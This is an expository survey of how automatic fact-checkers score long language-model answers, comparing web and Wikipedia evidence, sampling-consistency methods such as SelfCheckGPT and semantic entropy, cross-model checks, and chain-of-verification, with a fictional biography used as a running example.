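A source's failure to mention a claim is sometimes good evidence that the claim is false. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. Min and colleagues classed this as a contradiction, since one of the pages should have mentioned such a role. In their sample of 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a single sentence contradicted 43%, and another 23% counted as contradicted because a whole page didn't mention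 them. This reasoning requires a fairly complete source, so ten snippets that don't mention the Sørland Medal are much weaker evidence than a full biography that doesn't.

### When unsettled claims count as errors

Song and colleagues had three people label 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from models' answers on many topics. The labelers used only VeriScore's search results.

| Label | Claims | Share |
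| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: evidence missing | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: evidence conflicts | 7 | 2.2% |

Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". For 135 of the 144 claims in that category (94%), the search had not shown whether the claim was true or false.

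Many unsettled claims connect two things that no single search result mentions together. One model generated the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, but no search result covered both stuffed tigers and that period. Other claims summarize a career or a historical trend, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many documents.

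Song and colleagues read the full web pages behind the snippets for 15 inconclusive claims. Two of the claims were too vague to check, and the pages confirmed only one, the claim about Angular. The researchers then searched further for the remaining 12 and found weak evidence against one, leaving 11 unsettled.

Merging the categories makes a true but poorly documented fact look like a fabrication, because a checker finds no support for either. Suppose Tolvik had been less famous, and the web covered only six of ten facts about her life. A biography that gave all ten correctly would score 60%. The biography with three fabrications scored 70%, because good records confirmed everything else in it. Two scores can therefore differ partly because more has been written about one subject than the other.

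Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for three, including one about Wardere's memoir. Many of the other 27 were probably false, but a failed search doesn't prove it. The result is also specific to biographies by a 2023 model that made many errors. If the evidence stays the same, a model that fabricates less will have a larger share of true claims among its unsupported ones.

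The opposite rule, counting only contradicted claims as errors, would not penalize true claims that few sources mention, but it would miss many fabrications. No page is likely to state that Tolvik never won the Sørland Medal, especially if the medal doesn't exist. On Song and colleagues' 320 claims, the error rate would be 2.8% under this rule and 45% under the merged rule. Some developers, including Chen and colleagues, have nevertheless trained models with rewards that penalize only contradictions.

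A checker can label refuted claims separately from those with conflicting or insufficient evidence and let the reader decide how to treat them. Wan and colleagues' verifier assigns each claim one of five labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence or unverifiable. The checker drops unverifiable claims, which should not have been on the list of claims to check. The final score, however, counts claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence the same as refuted ones.

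### Changing the evidence source

Amatya and colleagues tested how much the evidence source matters by checking the same biography claims with the same verifier, first using VeriScore's web search and then using the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. When they switched to Wikipedia, precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0% for an untrained Llama model and by about twenty points for the four trained versions that wrote long answers.

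The change also affected how the models ranked. FLAME and FactGRPO are two methods for training models to be more factual. With web evidence, the models trained with these methods had slightly lower precision than the model without this training. With Wikipedia, both had higher precision, and the improvement was statistically significant for FactGRPO. A developer could therefore choose a different model depending on the evidence source.

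Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, and almost none that the web did not. For the untrained model, the two sources gave different verdicts on 27% of claims, so almost all of these must be claims that only the web supported. This gap is larger than Min and colleagues' search suggests, since they found web support for just 10% of the claims that Wikipedia did not support.

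Several things could explain the difference. Min and colleagues started from verdicts by people who could read whole articles, whereas Amatya and colleagues' program retrieved 25-word windows. Such a short window can cut off the name or date needed to check a claim, so some of the lost support may have been elsewhere in the article. The verifier may also have accepted weak evidence from the web. The experiment shows that the whole procedure for finding evidence matters, but not how much of the effect is due to Wikipedia's coverage.

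By contrast, *FactAlign* (2024), which describes another training method, reports that replacing SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia retriever to save money had very little effect on the results. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a large drop in the score. If Wikipedia supported exactly half as many claims in every answer, the correlation would still be perfect. Longer answers also tend to contain more supported claims whichever source the checker uses, which raises the correlation.

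Still, some comparisons between models hold when the evidence source changes. Amatya and colleagues retested the released FactAlign model. On a 100-point score that combines precision and recall, it beat its starting model by 2.7 points with web search and by 3.1 points with a collection of 33 million Wikipedia passages. The result may have held up better because that collection covers far more than one article per question.

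### The cost of checking

Checking each claim separately is slow and expensive. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore took about 100 seconds per answer on answers that averaged 14 sentences and 23 claims. Each answer needed 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 using commercial models to check 400 answers written by GPT-4o, or about $2.60 per answer. Min and colleagues had paid people $4 to check each biography. To make VeriScore cheaper, Song and colleagues trained small open models to extract and judge the claims.

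Wan and colleagues give formulas for the number of calls that several checkers make. The table shows the results for an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, and also includes VeriFastScore, the faster checker that Rajendhran and colleagues built. The figures assume that SAFE runs five searches per claim and that FaStfact, Wan and colleagues' own checker, processes the whole answer at once.

| Checker | Model calls | Web searches |
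| --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 37 | 0 |
| SAFE | 198 | 115 |
| VeriScore | 37 | 23 |
| VeriFastScore | 1 | 14 |
| FaStfact | 1, plus 1 per claim it looks up | 1 per claim it looks up |

VeriFastScore saves calls by searching before it splits the answer into claims. It uses each sentence as a query and combines all the snippets, about 186 per answer, into one text. A small Llama model takes the answer and the snippets as input and outputs every claim with its verdict. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on thousands of answers that VeriScore had already checked. Prompting alone was not enough. GPT-4o, given only instructions and three examples, produced scores that correlated with VeriScore's at 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the trained model.

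Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. But their average times, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give a ratio of 4.5. They may have calculated the speedup for each answer and then averaged those speedups.

A whole sentence can make a poor query. The third sentence of Tolvik's biography, "She researched the corrosion of ships' hulls and won the Sørland Medal," doesn't contain her name, so the search may return pages about other people. Rajendhran and colleagues found that only 17% of the web pages from VeriScore's searches also turned up when they searched by sentence. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave another 18% a different verdict and missed 15%. Matching VeriScore is also a limited goal, because a model trained on its verdicts learns its mistakes too. The correlation with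 VeriScore across whole models was higher, at 0.94, so VeriFastScore is better suited to comparing models than to checking a single answer.

FaStfact skips searches that seem unnecessary. As its model extracts each claim, it judges the claim from memory, choosing among "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant" and three less certain labels. The checker accepts the judgment only if the label is one of the first three and the model gave it a high enough probability. Otherwise, it searches the web for the claim, downloads the full pages, and gives the verifier the sections that share the most words with the claim. In Wan and colleagues' tests, FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE.

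The pre-check reuses the no-context method and has the same main weakness. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from its own biographies without evidence, it rated 90.1% of them as supported, while people rated 58.3% as supported. If the checking model has learned the same falsehood as the model it is checking, it may approve the claim with high confidence, and no search takes place. FaStfact's probability threshold reduces this risk only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

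Full pages clearly help with some claims, such as the one about smartphone sales. Such cases may be uncommon, judging by Song and colleagues' small sample of 15 inconclusive claims. Full pages can't settle a claim if nobody has published the relevant information.

### Wrong and circular evidence

A checker that searches the web also depends on the quality of what it finds, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. In their smartphone example, eight of the ten passages that FaStfact retrieved came from a single page of smartphone statistics. One part of that page gives 2023 sales as 1.34 billion phones. Another gives manufacturers' shipments that year as 43 billion, more than five phones for every person on Earth, and lists the source as "Smartphone Sales Statistics", the opening words of the page's own title.

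FaStfact still reached the right verdict, because the sales figures it used were plausible. A research article among the other passages also gave 2015 sales as 1.4 billion. But the same page would have supported a model's claim that manufacturers shipped 43 billion smartphones in 2023.

Wikipedia has similar errors on a smaller scale. The sentence about Nadiadwala's "various" awards cites a news article that doesn't support it. A verifier given the sentence but not the article can't detect the error.

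Repetition can make an error look well established. Suppose someone posts the model's biography of Tolvik on a website, and two other sites copy it. A checker that later searches for the Sørland Medal may find three pages that match the claim word for word, all written by the model being checked. FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore, VeriFastScore and FaStfact have no separate step for checking whether pages are independent of one another or written by a model. VeriScore includes each link in the verifier's input, so a capable model might give less weight to an obscure site, but the verifier can't trace where the site got its information. Searching only Wikipedia would keep out most such copies, but it would also lead the checker to reject true claims like the one about Wardere's memoir.

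## Checking claims against repeated samples from the same model

A checker can also test a claim without documents by asking the same model the same question several times and measuring how often the claim recurs. This measure is called sampling consistency. The method avoids errors from inaccurate web pages and can test claims about subjects that have little written about them. It assumes that a model will state a fact nearly every time if the fact was common in its training text, but will vary the details it invents.

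*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the assumption with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so a program that picks words at random according to these probabilities will produce different professions when run repeatedly. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the program always picks the most probable word, and at 1 it follows the model's probabilities.

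### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT starts with a main answer generated at temperature 0 and collects 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1. It compares each sentence of the main answer with these samples and scores it from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the sentence is more likely to be false. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making this comparison, and two worked best.

In the **prompt variant**, a language model reads one sample and says whether it supports the sentence. The result x is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for any other reply. The score is the average over all N samples:

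> score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

The **entailment variant** uses a smaller model trained to judge whether one text entails another. For each sample, this model gives a raw number E for entailment, a raw number C for contradiction, and a third for "neutral", which SelfCheckGPT discards. The other two give a probability of contradiction:

> p = exp(C) / (exp(E) + exp(C))

The score is the average of p over the samples.

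Suppose SelfCheckGPT tests the fabricated sentence "Maren Tolvik won the Sørland Medal" against 20 new biographies. Three mention the medal, and the other 17 name a different prize or none at all. The prompt variant gives the sentence a score of 17/20, or 0.85, so a checker with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. If all 20 mentioned the medal, the score would be 0 and the checker would miss the fabrication.

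The original biography mentions the medal in the same sentence as a true claim. SelfCheckGPT would give both claims a single score, a weakness that Manakul and colleagues acknowledge.

The two variants also differ when a sample doesn't mention the claim. A biography that mentions no prizes doesn't support the sentence about the medal, so the prompt variant counts it fully against that sentence. The entailment variant lacks the "neutral" label, which would fit best, so p depends on two labels that both fit badly.

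### The test on GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found 516 accurate sentences, 631 with some false information and 761 that were entirely invented, so 73% of the sentences were not factual.

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw this curve, one ranks the sentences by score and flags them one at a time, starting with the most suspect. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of all false sentences flagged so far. The area is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%.

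A random ranking has about the same precision at every cutoff, equal to the share of false sentences in the data, so chance performance is 73.0 out of 100 on the main task. The harder task leaves out 32 passages that GPT-3 invented entirely, and the checker must find only the entirely invented sentences in the rest. These are 485 of the remaining 1,632 sentences, so chance performance is 29.7.

| Method | All false sentences | Harder task |
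| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average word probabilities | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment variant | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Prompt variant with a reference text | 93.6 | 65.3 |

The 93.4 is less impressive than it looks, because a checker that flagged every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. On the harder task, only about half of the sentences the checker flagged were ones it was supposed to find. Some of the others contained smaller errors, which this task doesn't count.

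For the last row of the table, Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. This made almost no difference on the easier task but added 12 points on the harder one. They gave the checker the right paragraph, so a checker that had to search for its own evidence would probably gain less. Still, the result suggests that a good document, when one exists, is better evidence than 20 samples.

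The prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT takes a lot of computation because it compares each sentence in a passage with each sample. Passages had eight sentences on average, so 20 samples meant about 160 comparisons per passage. With only four samples, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages and the human scores fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, such as "1908" and "She was born in 1908". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measure how much the meaning varies across a model's repeated answers to a question. They do this to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for no good reason when the model answers again. For example, when they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib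 targets, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

The method asks the same question ten times and groups answers that entail each other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

> semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If the model's probabilities aren't available, p(c) is the share of the answers in that group.

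Suppose a model is asked for Tolvik's birth year ten times. If it says 1908 five times, 1911 three times and 1905 twice, the entropy is 1.03. Ten different years would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. If it says 1908 every time, the entropy is 0, even though the right year is 1911.

Grouping can also go wrong. A model correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Some of the new answers gave the full date and one gave only the year, so the method put them in different groups and flagged the correct answer as a confabulation.

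Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on short answers using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

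Long answers need an extra step because a new biography may discuss Tolvik's family where the first one discussed her career. Such variation is not evidence of whether a claim is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 split each biography into claims, write six questions for each claim (such as "In which city was Tolvik born?"), and answer each question three times. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the six questions. Writing and answering the questions takes about 20 model calls per claim, or about 200 for Tolvik's biography.

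On 150 claims from biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues' method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But only 45 of the claims were wrong, and they did not compare the method with checking each claim directly against new biographies.

### The 2026 comparison

Bouchard and colleagues did make that comparison. They collected answers from five models to 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about science and geography. For each prompt, they sampled ten more answers. They then compared three main ways of scoring a claim:

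- **Claim-response entailment** averages the probability that each sampled answer entails the claim.
- **Graph-based scoring** splits every sample into claims as well, links each claim to the answers that entail it, and gives higher scores to claims that are central in the resulting network.
- **Question-based scoring** turns the claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how well the answers agree. Semantic entropy for long answers is one version of this.

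The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method. The last column shows the extra model calls for an answer with 25 claims, based on Bouchard and colleagues' formulas.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph-based | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
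| Question-based | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

Claim-response entailment, which is the simplest method and needs the least computation, was the best or within 0.01 of the best every time. Using more than five samples brought almost no further improvement. Question-based scoring did worse than asking the model how confident it was in each claim, partly because very short claims, such as the one about Katherine Ryan's profession, make poor questions. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and asked six questions about each instead of one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

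The comparison also helps settle how to score a claim when a sample doesn't mention it. Bouchard and colleagues tried SelfCheckGPT's approach of discarding "neutral", and another that counted only contradictions against a claim. Plain entailment, which gives a claim little credit in that case, beat both for every model and both sets of prompts. In these data, then, claims that other samples left out were more often wrong. However, the "correct" labels came from a model that compared each claim with a Wikipedia article, so true details missing from the article counted as errors. Samples may leave out the same obscure details, which would make plain entailment look better than it is.

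Even at the best AUROC, 0.80, the method ranks a wrong claim as safer than a right one in a fifth of pairs. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, that would remove about 23 of the 28 errors, but also about 27 of the 72 true claims. A reader who wants only reliable facts might accept losing more than a third of the correct information.

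Most of the methods were also poorly calibrated, so a claim with a score of 0.85 did not necessarily have an 85% chance of being right.

### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling can't expose an error that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover common misconceptions learned from training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *SAC3*, where they asked ChatGPT whether 3691 is a prime number, which it is. All three sampled answers were that it is not. Two gave 7 and 13 as divisors, and the other gave 7 and 19.

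Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors in short answers to science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if the main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. For a small Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

That drop is almost guaranteed, since Tan and colleagues selected errors whose meaning didn't vary between samples. But a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which doesn't use repeated samples, also fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this holds for newer models, sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature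 of 0.5, though, and some of the self-consistent errors might have varied at 1.

Training can also make a model give the same answer more often. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) collected ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning. Comparing samples gives all these answers the same score, so it can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

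Liu then compared the version of Qwen3-14B that had only learned to predict text with the version trained to follow instructions. The share of questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. In another family of models, most of the increase came from preference training. The effect was much weaker elsewhere, at 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model, so it depends on how developers train a model. It also depends on how one measures similarity. Liu's main method compared overlapping pairs of words, and a method based on similarity of meaning raised the 40% figure to 79%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. A developer who rewarded a model for consistent samples could make the problem worse by training it to repeat its fabrications.

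### True claims that a model rarely mentions

The opposite mistake is to flag a true claim because the samples leave it out. Suppose only 3 of 20 new biographies mention that Tolvik taught in Trondheim, because the others are short and cover only her research and her book. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant would score this true claim 0.85, the same as the invented medal.

The problem is likely to be worst for minor details in short answers about subjects with many facts to choose from. Asking about the detail directly avoids it, since a model that has learned where Maren Tolvik taught can answer "Where did Maren Tolvik teach?" This is the main argument for question-based scoring, although the method performed poorly in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison.

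Samples can also contradict a true claim. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Its answer at temperature 0 was correct, but several answers at a higher temperature were wrong, so a checker that compared them would have flagged the correct answer.

### Rephrased questions and other models

Rephrasing a question can expose an error that a model repeats across samples. ChatGPT gave the right answer when Zhang and colleagues asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" instead of "Is 3691 a prime number?" Their checker, SAC3, has a model write ten versions of a question and compares the answers to them with the original answer. It can also ask a second model the questions.

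On 500 questions about prime numbers, rephrasing raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99. This was an unusually easy test, because every number was prime and the correct answer was always "yes". On open questions from two existing test sets, AUROC rose less, from 0.74 to 0.81 on one and from 0.71 to 0.77 on the other.

Adding a second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But a second model can also fail to answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested false answers about senators, checking with a small model, Falcon-7B, caught only 21%, because Falcon refused many of the questions. Rephrasing the questions for ChatGPT caught 97%.

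Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, studied how much error detection could improve using only samples from a single model. They trained a neural network to predict errors from a table showing how strongly each sample entailed every other, and used its performance to estimate the best performance achievable. The best existing methods were already close to this limit. Adding answers from a second model raised the limit, sometimes even when the second model was weaker than the first.

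To save money, Xue and colleagues query the second model only when the first model's consistency is in a middle range. If the first model's answers agree strongly, the checker accepts them. This is efficient on average, but errors that the first model repeats consistently are never checked by the second model, which is the most likely to reveal them.

All these tests used questions with short answers. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) tried the idea on longer answers in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*. Their checker, FINCH-ZK, collects samples from several models using reworded prompts and compares each sentence of the answer with every sample. A sample that contradicts the sentence counts as 1, one that supports it counts as 0, and one that doesn't address it counts as 0.5.

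Goel and colleagues tested FINCH-ZK on 847 answers that people had labeled sentence by sentence, and reported F1, which combines precision and recall. FINCH-ZK scored 49.2 out of 100 for sentences, compared with 46.8 for an improved version of SelfCheckGPT, and 65.1 for whole answers, compared with 62.0. When they took all the samples from one model, the score for whole answers fell to 62.0, so that gain seems to come from using several models. At the sentence level, more than half of FINCH-ZK's flags were wrong, and it missed almost half of the false sentences. Other models help, but the large gains on short questions did not carry over to this test.

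### Languages with less training text

Models make more errors in languages that are rare in their training text, and sampling might fail there too. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capital cities, average accuracy was 77% in English and about 28% in Bengali (64% lower).

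Datta and colleagues found that switching from English to another language changed the detectors' AUROC much less than the models' accuracy. On the capitals questions in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, accuracy changed about five to seven times as much as AUROC did for a simple version of SelfCheckGPT that counts words, and about four to five times as much for semantic entropy. Detectors that used the models' internal activations did better than both in every language. The answers were single names, so it isn't clear whether the pattern holds for long answers.

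A detector that catches a constant share of errors still misses more of them when the model makes more. Suppose a checker catches 70% of wrong answers in both English and Bengali. At the accuracy rates above, about 7 of every 100 English answers would be wrong and go unnoticed, compared with about 22 of every 100 in Bengali.

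## Having the model question its own draft

A model that gets a fact wrong in a long answer may get it right when the fact is all it has to supply. Chain-of-verification uses this to correct an answer as well as check it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, all carried out by the same model:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the user's question as usual.
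2. **Plan.** It receives the question and the draft, and writes new questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. **Answer.** It answers the new questions.
4. **Revise.** It receives the draft with the questions and answers, and writes a final version.

For Tolvik's biography, the model might generate questions about her birth year, her medals and her books. If its new answer for the birth year is 1911 and the draft has 1908, the final version can change the year or leave it out. But the invented textbook, *Iron in Cold Water*, will stay if the model names it again in answer to the question about books.

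### What the model can see while it answers

Language models tend to repeat text from their input. If the draft is in the prompt, a model asked for Tolvik's birth year may copy 1908 from it. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared versions that differ in what the model sees during the answering step.

| Version | What the model sees while answering | When it compares the answers with the draft |
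| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers | While writing the final version |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers | While writing the final version |
| Factored | One question | While writing the final version |
| Factor-and-revise | One question | In a separate prompt for each question, before revising |

The factored version needs more model calls than the two-step version, but a mistake in one answer can't affect the next. In factor-and-revise, the extra prompt labels each fact in the draft as consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent with the new answer, and the final response uses the consistent parts.

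Hiding the draft doesn't help if the question contains the fabrication. For example, "When did Maren Tolvik win the Sørland Medal?" implies that she won it. Asking "Which medals did Maren Tolvik win?" avoids this.

A yes/no question contains the claim being checked, and the model can agree with that claim even when it is false. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, it correctly said 29 July 1957, but it also said yes when they asked whether he was born on 27 July. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named the hospital in Washington where he was born.

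The effect was measured on 55 requests for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films. Without checking, 12% of the listed items were correct. The factored version raised this to 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In the joint version, both kinds of question gave 15%, perhaps because the model could read the draft's claim whichever kind it was answering.

### Results on biographies

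The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts included worked examples. The table shows the results for biographies. The last two columns multiply the average FActScore by the average number of claims, so they are approximate.

| Version | FActScore | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
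| Draft, unchecked | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-and-revise removed about half of the unsupported claims and only about half a supported claim per biography. The joint and factored versions removed fewer unsupported claims and three to four times as many supported ones. Comparing each answer with the draft separately seems to have preserved true claims.

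Shorter answers tend to be more accurate anyway. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, GPT-4o's precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. But length can't explain most of the gain here, because the joint and factor-and-revise biographies were about the same length but their scores differed by more than ten points.

An automatic checker produced all these scores, and nobody graded the revised biographies by hand. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that their method beat PerplexityAI, which scored 61.6 on the ensemble version of FActScore. Human graders had given PerplexityAI 71.5%, about the same as the best chain-of-verification score, and PerplexityAI's biographies contained more than three times as many claims.

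### Why separate questions do better

The method relies on models answering separate questions about facts more accurately than they state those facts in a longer answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave Llama 56 requests such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", and about 17% of the people it listed were correct. When they asked a separate question about each person, Llama answered about 70% correctly. ChatGPT similarly listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born.

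These two figures measure different tasks, though. The list task involves naming people born in a given city, while the separate question asks for the city where a given person was born. A model could correctly answer where Clinton was born and still be bad at listing politicians by birthplace.

Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, made a closer comparison by asking 16 models for 3,000 facts, first one at a time and then in groups of five within a longer question. All but the two smallest models were more accurate on single questions, but most scored between 30% and 50% in both formats, so the gap was much smaller than the one between 17% and 70%. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

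Accuracy also depended on a fact's place in the longer question, falling from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Early errors causing later ones may explain little of this drop. When *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* put a wrong birth date in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, precision fell by only half a point in the following sentence and did not fall over the rest of the biography. The paper's main explanation for errors in long answers is that a model uses up the facts it knows well and continues with ones it knows less well. If so, asking about a claim separately will often reveal that the model is unsure of it without producing the right answer.

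### Detecting, deleting and correcting

Chain-of-verification detects disagreement between two answers from the same model. It doesn't show which answer is right, but the final version can resolve the conflict by dropping the claim. Even a wrong answer to a verification question can therefore lead the model to remove a false claim. If ChatGPT had wrongly said that Clinton was born in Denver, that would still have been a reason to take her off the New York list.

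True claims disappear in the same way. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but it also cut correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. Roughly that loss would result if the model answered about 30% of the separate questions incorrectly.

The biographies also suggest mostly deletion. If the model had replaced many false claims with true ones, the number of supported claims should have risen, unless it deleted as many true ones. The results showed more sign of correction on 418 questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the printing press and when. Precision rose from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%, so the revised answers contained more correct information than the drafts.

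If the model repeats an error when asked about it directly, the two answers agree and the error survives, as self-consistent errors do when a checker compares samples. Results from ul Islam and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a separate question can't help. In most models, the answers in the two formats were both right or both wrong for about 75% of facts, and both wrong was always more common than both right. By that calculation, both answers were wrong for roughly 38% to 63% of facts, depending on the model.

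A checker would still flag some of those pairs, because the two wrong answers can differ. In one example, the long answer dates the First Punic War to 264–241 AD and the short one to 264–243 BCE, but the correct dates are 264–241 BCE. The checker could notice the conflict but would have no correct answer to substitute. For these models, asking a separate question could correct an error in the long answer in at most about a quarter of cases.

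### Newer models

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested chain-of-verification on short problems. On three of the hardest test sets, it led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to correct 40.8% of its wrong answers and change 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. They conclude that such methods bring only marginal gains for reasoning models, which already do some checking. That conclusion rests largely on DeepSeek-V3, whose accuracy barely changed. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, improved considerably on most tests under self-correction methods that use no outside evidence.

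Whether those rates help depends on how many errors the draft contains. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give a formula for the error rate after correction:

> e₁ = e₀(1 − d·r) + (1 − e₀)·f·b

Here e₀ is the share of claims that were wrong in the draft. A wrong claim is flagged with probability d and, once flagged, fixed with probability r. A correct claim is flagged with probability f and, once flagged, made wrong with probability b.

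With the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, d·r is 0.408 and f·b is 0.075. If 30% of answers were wrong at the start, checking would reduce this to 23%. If only 5% were wrong, checking would raise it to about 10%, because there would be many more right answers to spoil. Checking breaks even when about 16% of answers are wrong at the start. This is only an illustration, because a more accurate model would probably spoil fewer right answers and the formula leaves out claims that the model deletes. But it shows why a method that helped Llama 65B might do little for a model with few errors.

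Polat and colleagues also tested chain-of-verification directly, on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models answered questions about chemicals and materials. The error rates cover only answers that gave a readable value.

| Value requested | Unchecked | Chain-of-verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal symmetry group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
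| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Checking the molecular formulas against a database and giving the model the correct value after each failed check cut the error rate from about 22% to 4%. The models readily adopted the corrections, so the errors came from missing facts. These averages are a poor guide to the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 got only 1% of the formulas wrong without any checking, while Qwen got 46% wrong. The questions also required one particular value, so a model could not leave out a doubtful detail as easily as it could in a biography.

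Polat and colleagues also added a check that compared repeated samples. It raised the share of formation-energy errors detected from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The check also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and when a model tried again without a reference value, it often produced another wrong number.

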